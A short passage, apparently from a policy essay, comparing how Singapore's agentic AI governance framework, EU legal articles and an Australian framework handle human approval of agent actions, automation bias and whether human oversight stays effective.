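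Guidance written for agents is more specific but not binding. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to decide which actions need human approval, warns about automation bias, and asks them to check that human oversight remains effective over time. That comes closer to requiring evidence than anything in Article 14 or Article 22. The Australian framework by Reid and colleagues helps organisations identify oversight that cannot keep up with agents, but does not require them to fix it.
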